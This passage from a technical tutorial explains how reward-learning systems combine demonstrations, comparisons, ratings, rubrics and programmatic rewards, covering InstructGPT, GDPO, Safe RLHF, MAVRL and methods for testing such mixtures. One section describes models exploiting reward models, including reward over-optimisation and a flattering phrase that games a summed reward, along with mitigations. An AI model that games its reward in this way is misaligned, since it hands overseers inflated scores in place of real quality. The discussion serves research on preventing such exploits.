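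A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, which are strongly correlated. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They therefore processed each prompt's comparisons together and divided the total penalty by the number of pairs, so that every ranking has the same weight regardless of its length. Dividing by the number of pairs is the earlier correction for correlated answers with ρ set to 1.

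People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred it 73% of the time to a model of that size trained only on demonstrations, which is the better measure of what the later training stages added. InstructGPT was trained on comparisons in addition to the demonstrations, so the 73% figure reflects the value of more feedback and doesn't show whether mixing the two kinds helps within a fixed budget.

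Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some older tasks, such as reading comprehension and translating from French. The team reduced this decline by mixing in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on, and the contractors liked the results just as much.

### The penalty as policy shaping

We can work out exactly which policy the third stage is aiming for. For a single prompt, the expected penalised reward is

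Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Write r(y) as β ln exp(r(y)/β), and the two logarithms in the bracket combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) becomes a proper policy, π*, once we divide it by its total over all answers, Z. The expected penalised reward is then

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π*(y)]

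The first term doesn't depend on π. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same result to steer agents whose inner workings the developer cannot access.

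In InstructGPT, the reference policy π_ref came from demonstrations and the reward r from comparisons, so the optimal policy is the product of a factor learned from demonstrations and a factor learned from comparisons. The Advise algorithm likewise multiplied a learner's own policy by one inferred from "right" and "wrong" labels.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, while people prefer B to A in 75% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(r) is three times as large for B. With β at 1, A gets a weight of 0.6 × 1 and B gets 0.4 × 3, so B's probability rises to 67%. With β at 5, the comparisons have little effect and B gets 45%. With β at 0.1, the factor of 3 becomes 3¹⁰, about 59,000, and B gets more than 99.99%.

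If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, further training can't restore it, however high its reward. Training could in theory restore a very unlikely answer, but the model has to generate it at least once before the reward model can score it.

### Fitting one reward to both kinds of evidence

*Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that multiplying the reference policy by exp(r/β) is the wrong way to combine demonstrations and preferences. If people's demonstrations follow the exponential-choice formula, the reference policy already contains an estimate of the reward. Multiplying by exp(r/β) adds a second estimate of the same reward to the first, though one would expect to average the two.

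Suppose 75% of demonstrators write answer B and 75% of judges prefer it. With β at 1, the product gives odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, so the model writes B 90% of the time. That is correct if one answer is right and each source is independent evidence about which, but it is an error if the model is meant to reproduce the spread of human choices. Li and colleagues assume the model is meant to reproduce that spread, and much of the theoretical case against the staged pipeline depends on this assumption.

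Their other objection, that the product ignores how much data each factor is based on, holds on either view. In their example, two answers are equally good, 100 demonstrations split 50–50, and ten comparisons happen to split 6–4. The product gives the first answer a probability of 0.6, because the evenly split demonstrations have no effect on it. Pooling the evidence gives (50 + 6) / (100 + 10), or 0.51. If ten demonstrations split 6–4 and 100 comparisons split evenly, the staged pipeline again gives 0.6 and pooling again gives 0.51. A different β can't fix this second case, because the error is in the reference policy.

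Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), looks for the reward r that maximises

α L_demo(π_r) + L_comp(r)

where π_r is the policy that is optimal for r under a KL penalty. L_demo is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under that policy, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and L_comp is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of the comparisons. The designer sets α, which balances the two.

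Training alternates between improving the policy against the current reward and adjusting the reward. The adjustment makes preferred answers score higher than rejected ones and demonstrations score higher than the model's latest answers. A demonstration thus works like a comparison in which the human answer is preferred, much like the automatic labels in the Atari system. The effect fades as the model's answers come to resemble the demonstrations.

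Li and colleagues compared this with the staged pipeline on three simulated walking robots, using 10,000 demonstration samples and 20,000 comparisons. AIHF earned far more of the true reward, averaged over three runs. But the demonstrations came from the best behaviour and the comparisons from low- and medium-quality behaviour, so a reward model trained only on the comparisons had no examples of expert behaviour. For the Hopper robot, demonstrations averaged 3,560 points, preferred behaviour 3,025 and rejected behaviour 2,345.

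They also trained small language models, with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, to give helpful answers. With 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, AIHF eventually scored higher than the staged pipeline and stayed closer to the reference policy. However, they used the same reward model to choose the demonstrations, which were the 10,000 highest-scoring answers in a public dataset, and to score the trained models. A method that relies more on the demonstrations would do well on such a test even if people didn't prefer its answers, and no people judged them.

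Interest in the underlying idea has since grown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews a research agenda built on it. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to infer a reward instead of copying, because the worst-case loss from copying grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple it. This is a bound, so it is a poor guide to typical losses.

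Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested whether demonstrations alone can supply a reward. Their system, PARED, works much like the adversarial IRL described earlier, but it uses a simple classifier with only a small set of features of each answer. They report improvements for models both with and without prior supervised fine-tuning. The improvement in models that were already fine-tuned suggests that supervised fine-tuning leaves some of the information in demonstrations unused. This supports the premise of joint training, but PARED doesn't use comparisons, so it doesn't confirm the size of the gain that Li and colleagues reported.

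### Rewards from people, models and programs

A developer today may have several rewards for the same answer. A *preference model* is a reward model fitted to comparisons, usually made by people. A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs code against tests. A *rule check* is a program that tests something easier, such as an answer's format or length.

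A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, which an AI model usually applies. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. Each criterion had a label that set its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer being scored meets, divided by the total weight.

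A rubric with one criterion of each type has a total weight of 2.9. An answer that misses only the essential point scores 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66, and so does an answer that misses only the important and optional points. Most doctors would not call these two answers equally good. In a variant of the method, the AI judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This did better than the fixed weights, but it is harder to inspect because nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

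An AI model can also provide a signal on every token. In *on-policy distillation*, the model being trained writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The token's reward is ln π_teacher − ln π. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the model gave it 0.1, the reward is +1.6, and if the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.4, the reward is −3.7. A solution of 500 tokens therefore gets 500 rewards that show where the teacher would have written something else, instead of the single number a verifiable reward gives.

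The sum of these rewards over an answer has the same form as the penalty above, with the teacher in place of the reference policy. So if a developer combines distillation with another reward r, the optimal policy is π_teacher × exp(r/β), up to rescaling. With no other reward, the model can only become a copy of the teacher.

### Adding before or after normalising

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common way to combine reward models, which is to take a weighted sum of their scores. Under the KL penalty, each reward in the sum adds one more factor to the product of policies. But many training algorithms also rescale rewards, and it matters whether they do this before or after adding them.

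Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the model write several answers to one prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result estimates the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with a positive estimated advantage more likely.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, showed what this does to a sum of rewards. Suppose the model writes two answers, and two programs each give an answer 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

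| Answer 1 passes | Answer 2 passes | Score of answer 2 if rewards are added first | Score of answer 2 if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither check | One check | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Neither check | Both checks | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| One check | Both checks | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One check | The other check | 0 | 0 |

If the rewards are added before they are normalised, winning on both checks counts no more than winning on one, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the lead. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward separately before adding them, so a win on both checks counts twice as much as a win on one. It then normalises the totals across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as more rewards are added.

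Normalising first also addresses the mismatched scales that cause problems when averaging reward models. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, notes that without normalisation, a reward with a large spread can dominate the sum even if the designer gave the others substantial weights.

Separate normalisation preserves fewer differences between answers than Liu and colleagues suggest. In their example, two answers pass only the first check and a third passes only the second. Each answer totals 1, so adding before normalising gives all three a score of zero. They write that GDPO, which normalises each check separately, would give non-zero scores, but with equal weights it also gives zero. The normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first check and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so they cancel when added. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning,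 claims more carefully that answers with equal totals *generally* get different scores under separate normalisation.

GDPO also gives rare successes more influence. In a group of 16 answers, an answer that passes a check gets a standardised score of 0.97 if eight answers pass, and 3.75 if it is the only one. This nearly fourfold increase helps when the rare success is a correct proof, but it applies equally to a wrong answer that the checker accepted. GDPO also amplifies small differences in scores that barely vary, as standardising reward model scores does.

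Liu and colleagues tested the method on calling software tools, with one programmed reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The figures are averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

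The third row is surprising, since leaving out the division also makes a win on both checks count double. One possible reason is that correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so without the division a difference in format may have been too small to learn from.

Other papers soon used GDPO, including *Decomposer* and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a search agent on several rewards. Their use of GDPO shows that the method is convenient, but it doesn't amount to a retest.

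### Weights and gates

Normalising rewards puts them on one scale but doesn't make them equally easy to earn. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier to earn, and within about 100 steps a 1.5-billion-parameter model was earning nearly all of it, while its correctness fell.

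Giving length a smaller weight, the obvious remedy, can have little effect. With a 7-billion-parameter model, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made little difference, and more answers clearly exceeded the limit only at 0.25. Under GRPO, the weight can have no effect at all. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so short wrong answers are reinforced as strongly at a weight of 0.01 as at 1.

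A *gate* works better. The model gets the length reward only if its answer is also correct, so a short wrong answer earns nothing. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard mathematics competition:

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
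| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Three of the four trained models gave shorter responses but answered fewer questions correctly than the model they started from. Only GDPO with the gate improved both brevity and accuracy, and its accuracy rose by a modest 2.3 points. Once the gate was in place, changing the weight on length had the expected, gradual effect.

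Liu and colleagues say that GDPO consistently beats GRPO, but their tables contain exceptions. On one competition set, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2% with GRPO and 84.3% with GDPO. GDPO controlled length more reliably than it raised accuracy.

A gate needs a reliable condition that the model sometimes meets. If the model never solves a problem, the gated reward is always zero and the model learns nothing from it. If the check behind the gate can be fooled, one successful trick earns the model both rewards.

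### Constraints

A gate works when goals have a clear ranking, but some goals have to be pursued together. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Each comparison in the training data had to express all three goals at once, so the reward model learned a trade-off that the team ultimately didn't want.

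*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked people which answer in each pair was more helpful and, separately, which was less harmful. People also labelled each answer safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. A reward model, R, learned helpfulness from the first set of comparisons. A cost model, C, learned harmfulness from the second set and the safety labels. The labels set C's zero point at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which comparisons alone could not have done because they only determine the differences between scores.

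Asking about helpfulness and harm separately made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harm, but only 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

The system then maximises average helpfulness on the condition that average cost stays below a threshold. In practice it trains on

R − λC

and keeps adjusting λ. When the average cost is too high, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the model is safe enough, λ falls. At any moment this is still a weighted sum, but the designer chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of a weight, which is easier to explain and to defend.

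Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. (They call the fixed sum "reward shaping", though it lacks the guarantee that the term usually implies.) In GPT-4's judgments of the answers, very low and very high weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable one. Seven weights cover this range only coarsely, so a value in between might have done nearly as well.

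Over three rounds of training, the share of the model's answers that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find weaknesses and added the prompts that succeeded to the training data.

A limit on the average cost also allows occasional very harmful answers. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that there is also no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists a later method that constrains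 the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

### When the model exploits the reward

Language models can exploit flaws in a reward model, as some of the Atari learners did once the labelling stopped. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the learned reward almost always keeps rising during training, while true quality may stop improving or fall. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

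Reward model overoptimization is hard to measure with people, because they would have to judge answers throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore replaced them with a fixed "gold" reward model, which labelled the training data and provided the scores used as the true measure of answer quality. This setup leaves out the errors that arise when people's labels don't match what they really want.

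A KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimizing the learned reward, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a finding that, at a given distance from the reference policy, explicit penalties let a model gain more of the learned reward but no more of the true reward. Stopping training early at that distance does about as well.

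When rewards are added together, a flaw in one reward model can dominate the total. Suppose two reward models score ordinary answers between 0 and 1, but one mistakenly gives 10 to answers that contain a certain flattering phrase. Those answers then total at least 10, while ordinary answers total at most 2. Taking the lower of the two scores or capping each score would block this exploit, but neither helps if both models learned the same mistake from the same annotators.

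Breaking quality into parts can still help. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) builds its preference score from separately judged features of an answer. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of candidates, the gap between the learned score and the gold score grew for every model, but less for the compositional ones.

Moskovitz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training should aim for a certain level of reward instead of the maximum. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied this idea. The researchers first trained without a penalty and tracked both the reward model's score and an independent evaluation. They noted the score at which the evaluation stopped improving, called the proxy point. They then trained again to reach that score while keeping the model as close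 as possible to the reference policy. The original method allows several rewards, each with its own target. The method requires an independent evaluation good enough to locate the proxy points, and developers must keep that evaluation out of the training rewards, or the model will learn to exploit it too.

### Two recent recipes

The share of direct human feedback varies a great deal between published recipes:

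| Recipe | From people | From AI models | From programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Demonstrations and rankings | None | None |
| Safe RLHF (Peking University, 2023) | Comparisons of helpfulness and harm, safety labels | None | None |
| Rubrics as Rewards (Scale AI, 2025) | Some of the reference answers; rubrics in one variant | Most rubrics, and all grading | None |
| GDPO for coding (NVIDIA, 2026) | None | None | Tests passed, length, absence of errors |

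(The table covers the feedback and rewards described above, not the data behind the models that each team started from.)

The two latest recipes come from companies, but they are research experiments on 7-billion-parameter models and cover only the last stage of training. Both include a test of what one signal contributes.

**Scale AI** started from a model without supervised fine-tuning. An AI model wrote the rubrics in advance. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO updated the policy. For one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others:

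| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics scored about four points higher when the AI had a reference answer. These rubrics did as well as the physicians' own, which suggests that expert knowledge matters more than who writes the rubric. The weakest rubric and the rating with a reference answer are 0.3 points apart in the table, although Gunjal and colleagues state that even this rubric did significantly better.

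GPT-4o-mini also graded the finished models in the main tests, so part of the advantage may come from the models learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This is less of a concern on a multiple-choice science test, where the rubrics improved on the plain rating by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA took a model that could already reason at length and trained it with GDPO on 24,000 programming problems. They rewarded it for the share of tests its code passed and, only if the code passed every test, for staying within the length limit. They then added a third reward for code that runs without errors. On one benchmark, CodeContests, this cut the share of programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5%. The share of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%, and slightly more answers were too long. The third reward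 improved only what it directly measured, since a program can run without errors and still give the wrong output.

A pipeline can also use verifiable rewards for some prompts and rubrics for others. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which using verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either signal alone. This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty of combining rewards on different scales, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, and each prompt has only one kind of reward.

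## Testing whether the combination beats its parts

A system that learns from three signals has usually had more feedback than a system that learns from one, so a better score doesn't prove that mixing helped. Five tests, run in this order, separate the two explanations:

1. Train on each signal alone, with the same learning algorithm and as much tuning as the mixture gets. The mixture has to beat the best of these runs, not their average.
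2. Hold total human effort equal. Give each single signal the whole budget, then divide the same budget among the signals in the mixture.
3. Remove one signal at a time from the full mixture, and retune what remains.
4. Corrupt one signal at a time, first with random mistakes and then with the same mistake throughout.
5. Judge every run by an outcome that no part of training used, such as a task score hidden from the learner or the opinions of people who gave no training feedback.

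The designer should choose the outcome measure before the first run, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever one favours the mixture. Averaging separately trained reward models, as in the ensembles of Metz and colleagues, is a useful baseline because it shows whether fitting one reward jointly was worth the extra effort.

### Counting the effort

Researchers often skip the second test. In *PreferenceFlow* (2026), a robot policy that started from expert demonstrations succeeded 69% of the time, averaged over four tasks. Success rose to 78.5% with 10 episodes per task in which a person intervened, and to 90.5% with 50. The number of demonstrations stayed fixed, so we don't know what 50 more demonstrations would have achieved. The gains also shrank as interventions accumulated, and the last 10 episodes added only 1.5 points.

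Time is a better unit for comparing feedback than the number of answers. *GazeVLA* (2026) started with 10 minutes of robot data and found that adding 10 minutes of human demonstrations helped about as much as adding 20 minutes of robot data. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten expert users spend 21 minutes with each tool under test, and recorded how many preferences each user gave and how many of those contradicted the true reward. Without the count of contradictions, a tool that encouraged hasty answers would have looked efficient.

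### Removing one part at a time

The signal to remove can be the task reward. *OHP-RL* (2026) combines human guidance with a task reward on a real robot, and varies the weight on the guidance from state to state. Without reinforcement learning from the task reward, the robot pressed a bell successfully only 34% of the time. With the task reward and a fixed weight on the guidance, it succeeded 76% of the time.

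A removal can also cost something other than success. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses human interventions in two ways, to correct the learner's value estimates and to push its policy towards the person's actions. On an insertion task, the full method reached 90% success in 30 minutes. Without the correction it reached 60%, and without the push 80%. But the second removal raised the intervention rate the most, from 32.5% to 45%, so a table of success rates alone would have hidden most of its cost. (This test removes uses of a signal rather than a signal, since both parts rely on the same interventions.)

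Some parts of a combination make results worse unless another part is present. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that guides a robot towards useful positions and rescues it when it gets stuck. Without the rescue, the guided robot did worse than a baseline system because the guidance sometimes led it close to failure.

Removing one signal at a time can also make two useful signals look useless. In the corridor plan, the potential and the labels overlap, so removing either one changes little, but removing both leaves the learner choosing at random. The single-signal runs in the first test reveal this mistake.

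### How MAVRL fits four signals at once

*MAVRL*, presented by Baur, Metz and colleagues at the ICML conference in 2026, contains most of these tests. The system uses comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops to train a single *reward encoder*, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a mean and a variance for the reward. Training draws a reward from this distribution and checks how well it explains each piece of feedback. A second network estimates action values, which the formulas for demonstrations and stops require.

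Comparisons and demonstrations enter through the exponential formulas described earlier. For **ratings**, the system assumes that a person has a rough sense of a clip's total reward and reports which of several bands it falls into. The boundaries between the bands are called cutpoints, and the probability of rating k is

P(k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

where R is the clip's total reward, ψₖ₋₁ and ψₖ are the cutpoints on either side of band k, and F(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the ratings are poor, fair and good, with cutpoints at 1 and 3. A clip worth 2 gets "fair" with probability 0.46 and each of the others with probability 0.27. A clip worth 4 gets "good" with probability 0.73. The bands need not be equally wide, so the system doesn't have to assume that the step from poor to fair is as large as the step from fair to good.

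For **stops**, the system assumes that a person's patience runs out as mistakes build up. The probability of stopping at step τ, if the person hasn't stopped already, is

h = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated regret)

Each step adds its regret to a running total, and earlier regret is multiplied by ρ at each new step. A larger λ means a stricter person. For example, the corridor learner that steps left from square 1 and then bumps into the wall has regrets of 1.71 and 0.81. If λ and ρ are both 0.5, the person stops it after the first step with probability 0.57, after the second with probability 0.24, and not at all with probability 0.19.

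A learner that makes only perfect moves has no regret, so under this formula nobody would ever stop it. One accidental press during a flawless run would therefore have zero likelihood under the true reward. Designers who use the formula with real people should add a small chance of stopping for no reason.

Training maximises a single objective:

(sum over the kinds of feedback of their average log-likelihoods) − λ_KL × KL + λ_TD × consistency

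The KL term keeps the encoder's distribution close to a prior in which every reward has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The consistency term favors agreement between the two networks, meaning that the difference Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) should be a plausible reward for the step. For the corridor's step from square 1 to square 2, the difference is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which is the correct reward.

The objective has no hand-set weights between kinds of feedback, but it has several settings besides β. The researchers set λ_KL and λ_TD each to 0.5 or 1.0, separately for each environment and combination of signals. Someone also has to supply the rating scale, and λ and ρ for stops.

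Because the objective averages within each kind of feedback, 64 comparisons have no more total weight than one would. In the hospital example, by contrast, every answer multiplied the odds, so ten answers counted ten times as much as one. Averaging keeps many comparisons from overwhelming a single demonstration, but it also means that a bad demonstration keeps its influence however many comparisons contradict it.

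### What the mixture gained

Baur and colleagues tested *MAVRL* on three grids and three standard control tasks. Programs supplied all the feedback, and each result came from ten runs. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. In one grid, *MAVRL* scored 95.3 with all four signals and 78.3 with the best single signal. In LunarLander, the spacecraft task, adding the other three signals to demonstrations lowered the score from 115.7 to 93.5. Scores above 100 are possible because the policy trained on the true reward was not perfect.

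The mixture had the most feedback in these tests because combining the signals did not reduce the amount of each. In the grids of an earlier version of the paper, the mixture included 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration, while the learner it was compared with might have had only the one demonstration.

An appendix to the ICML paper gives every combination an equal budget. On the grids, a single informative signal often did better than all four combined, and a pair of signals scored best on each grid. Combining signals can still help under a fixed budget, but using every available signal is a poor default.

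The earlier version lists scores for many different budgets, which allows a simple check. Suppose a designer can afford a fixed number of answers and has to choose between comparisons, ratings, and half of each:

| Environment | Answers | Comparisons only | Ratings only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 128 | 29.7 | 75.0 | 49.5 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 128 | 15.0 | 75.0 | 20.0 |
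| Grid with a trap | 128 | 72.2 | 91.9 | 74.2 |
| Acrobot | 512 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 96.3 |
| CartPole | 512 | 67.1 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| LunarLander | 1,024 | −3.8 | 3.6 | 11.7 |

Ratings alone did best on all three grids. The mixture did best on the control tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. In Acrobot, 256 ratings alone scored 97.9, so the low score with 512 is probably a fluke. In LunarLander, 512 ratings alone scored 23.7, twice the mixture's score.

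The simulation also favoured ratings, because the program that produced them made no mistakes, whereas the one that produced comparisons did. The comparison program compared clips by their average reward per step, with a β of 5. If reaching a goal is worth 1, the program chooses a ten-step clip that reaches it once over a clip with no reward only 62% of the time. Real people would notice the goal far more often.

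More feedback sometimes lowered the score, which suggests that ten runs are too few for fine distinctions. On the cliff grid, the score was 62.6 with one demonstration and 32.0 with two. If every run either succeeds or fails outright, an average near 50 over ten runs has a standard error of about 16 points. By that rough standard, the 17-point lead of 95.3 over 78.3 is encouraging but not conclusive. According to the notes to the *MAVRL* code release, a single run may come out quite differently when retrained on another machine, and only the averages are stable.

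The paper tests single signals, pairs and all four together, but no sets of three, so it doesn't show the effect of removing one signal from the full set. Its results with fewer signals do show that adding a signal can hurt performance. In the earlier version, training on one demonstration gave a score of 65.0 on the sparse grid. Adding 64 comparisons lowered the score to −0.1, no better than random. The researchers suspect that the two kinds of feedback pulled the networks in conflicting directions. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same concern about the joint penalties of AILP, a baseline in the tests by Brown and colleagues.

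### Corrupting one signal

In the ICML version, the researchers also corrupted the feedback, first for each signal used alone, then for each in turn within the mixture, and finally for all four at once. The mixture kept at least 90% of its performance when they corrupted its comparisons, ratings or stops. When they corrupted its demonstrations, it kept 38% to 50% on two grids and 77% on the third.

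The mixture was robust to errors in three of its four signals, but those three couldn't make up for bad demonstrations. The averaging in the objective may partly explain this. A designer who gets this result should spend more on checking the demonstrations than on collecting more of the other signals.

An annotator who has misunderstood the task can make the same error in every kind of feedback, and corrupting one signal at a time doesn't test for this. Researchers can test for it by corrupting all the signals in the same direction, for example by simulating a person who wrongly believes that the learner should stop on square 2.

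### Accurate rewards and good policies

Kaufmann and colleagues say one advantage of reward models is that researchers can evaluate them in isolation, before training a policy on them. This is useful, but it can't replace a test of the policy. A policy may fail because the learned reward is wrong or because the learning algorithm couldn't maximise it, and a wrong reward may still lead to good behaviour.

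The usual measure of reward accuracy is the *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) mentioned earlier, which ignores potential-based additions and differences in scale. It also ignores a constant added to every step. If ρ is the correlation between what remains of the learned and true rewards across many possible moves, the distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The plain and shaped corridor rewards have a distance of 0.

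The earlier version of *MAVRL* reports both measures for the grids. These are three of its results for the cliff:

| Feedback | EPIC distance | Correlation implied | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and ratings | 0.466 | 0.57 | 49.5 |
| All four kinds | 0.468 | 0.56 | 90.8 |
| One demonstration | 0.646 | 0.17 | 62.6 |

The first two rewards are equally accurate, but one produced a far better policy. The third bears almost no relation to the true reward, yet it produced a better policy than the first. A policy depends on which action looks best in the states it visits, whereas EPIC counts errors everywhere, including on squares a sensible learner never enters. A single demonstration provides little information about those squares.

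A distance of zero is no guarantee either, because EPIC ignores the constant. In the corridor, a large enough constant made wandering forever earn more reward than reaching the goal.

An inaccurate reward that happens to produce a good policy may fail when the environment changes. Baur and colleagues tested this by freezing the learned rewards and using them to train new policies in changed environments, with more random grids or stronger gravity and wind for the spacecraft. Rewards learned from all four signals held up better than rewards learned from one. They also held up better than a policy that copied demonstrations, though that comparison was uneven because the copied policy got no practice in the new conditions. These results are probably the paper's best argument for combining signals, since a designer who needs a reward for only one fixed environment may do just as well with one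 good signal.

Computing EPIC requires the true reward. A designer who lacks it can set aside some comparisons and count how many the learned reward predicts correctly, or give people a known goal. In a user study for *CRED* (2026), for example, participants were told that a robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. The researchers then correlated the learned reward with the one those instructions defined. Assigning a goal tests how well people can convey it, but not whether the system would discover what they want for themselves.

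### What simulated feedback leaves out

Simulated people usually follow the formula that the learning system assumes, so testing with them leaves out one of the main risks of combining signals, which is that real people may not follow it. Simulation also can't show how people's mistakes in one kind of feedback relate to their mistakes in another, or how long each kind takes them to give. Baur and colleagues leave real feedback, with its biases and inconsistencies, to future work.

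Recent studies with people suggest that the size of this problem varies. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated a robot's behaviour. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, which a simulated teacher would not do. Yet policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings, so the algorithm was robust to this kind of noise.

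The five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) disagreed with the true reward more systematically. They compared pairs of clips with each clip's return displayed above it. In some pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. A program that answers from the return would never do this. Seeing the returns probably made the volunteers agree with the true reward more often than they would have otherwise.

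Corrections may be less reliable than simulations assume. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks and took over when it seemed to be failing. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A simulated teacher that always corrects in the right direction would make interventions look much more informative than they are. Interventions also took more effort than demonstrations for every participant, relative to the length of the best possible path, so a test that assumes they take little effort would also misjudge the budget.

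A designer should therefore repeat at least the first two tests with real people before relying on a mixture. A small pilot can measure how long each kind of feedback takes and how often people contradict themselves, and the designer can then use those figures in the simulation.

### From symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The learner goes in loops and doesn't finish | Approval added as a bonus; a constant error in every step's reward; a potential that isn't zero at the end of an episode | Add up the discounted reward for looping and for finishing. Set the final potential to zero. Move approval from the reward to the choice of action. |
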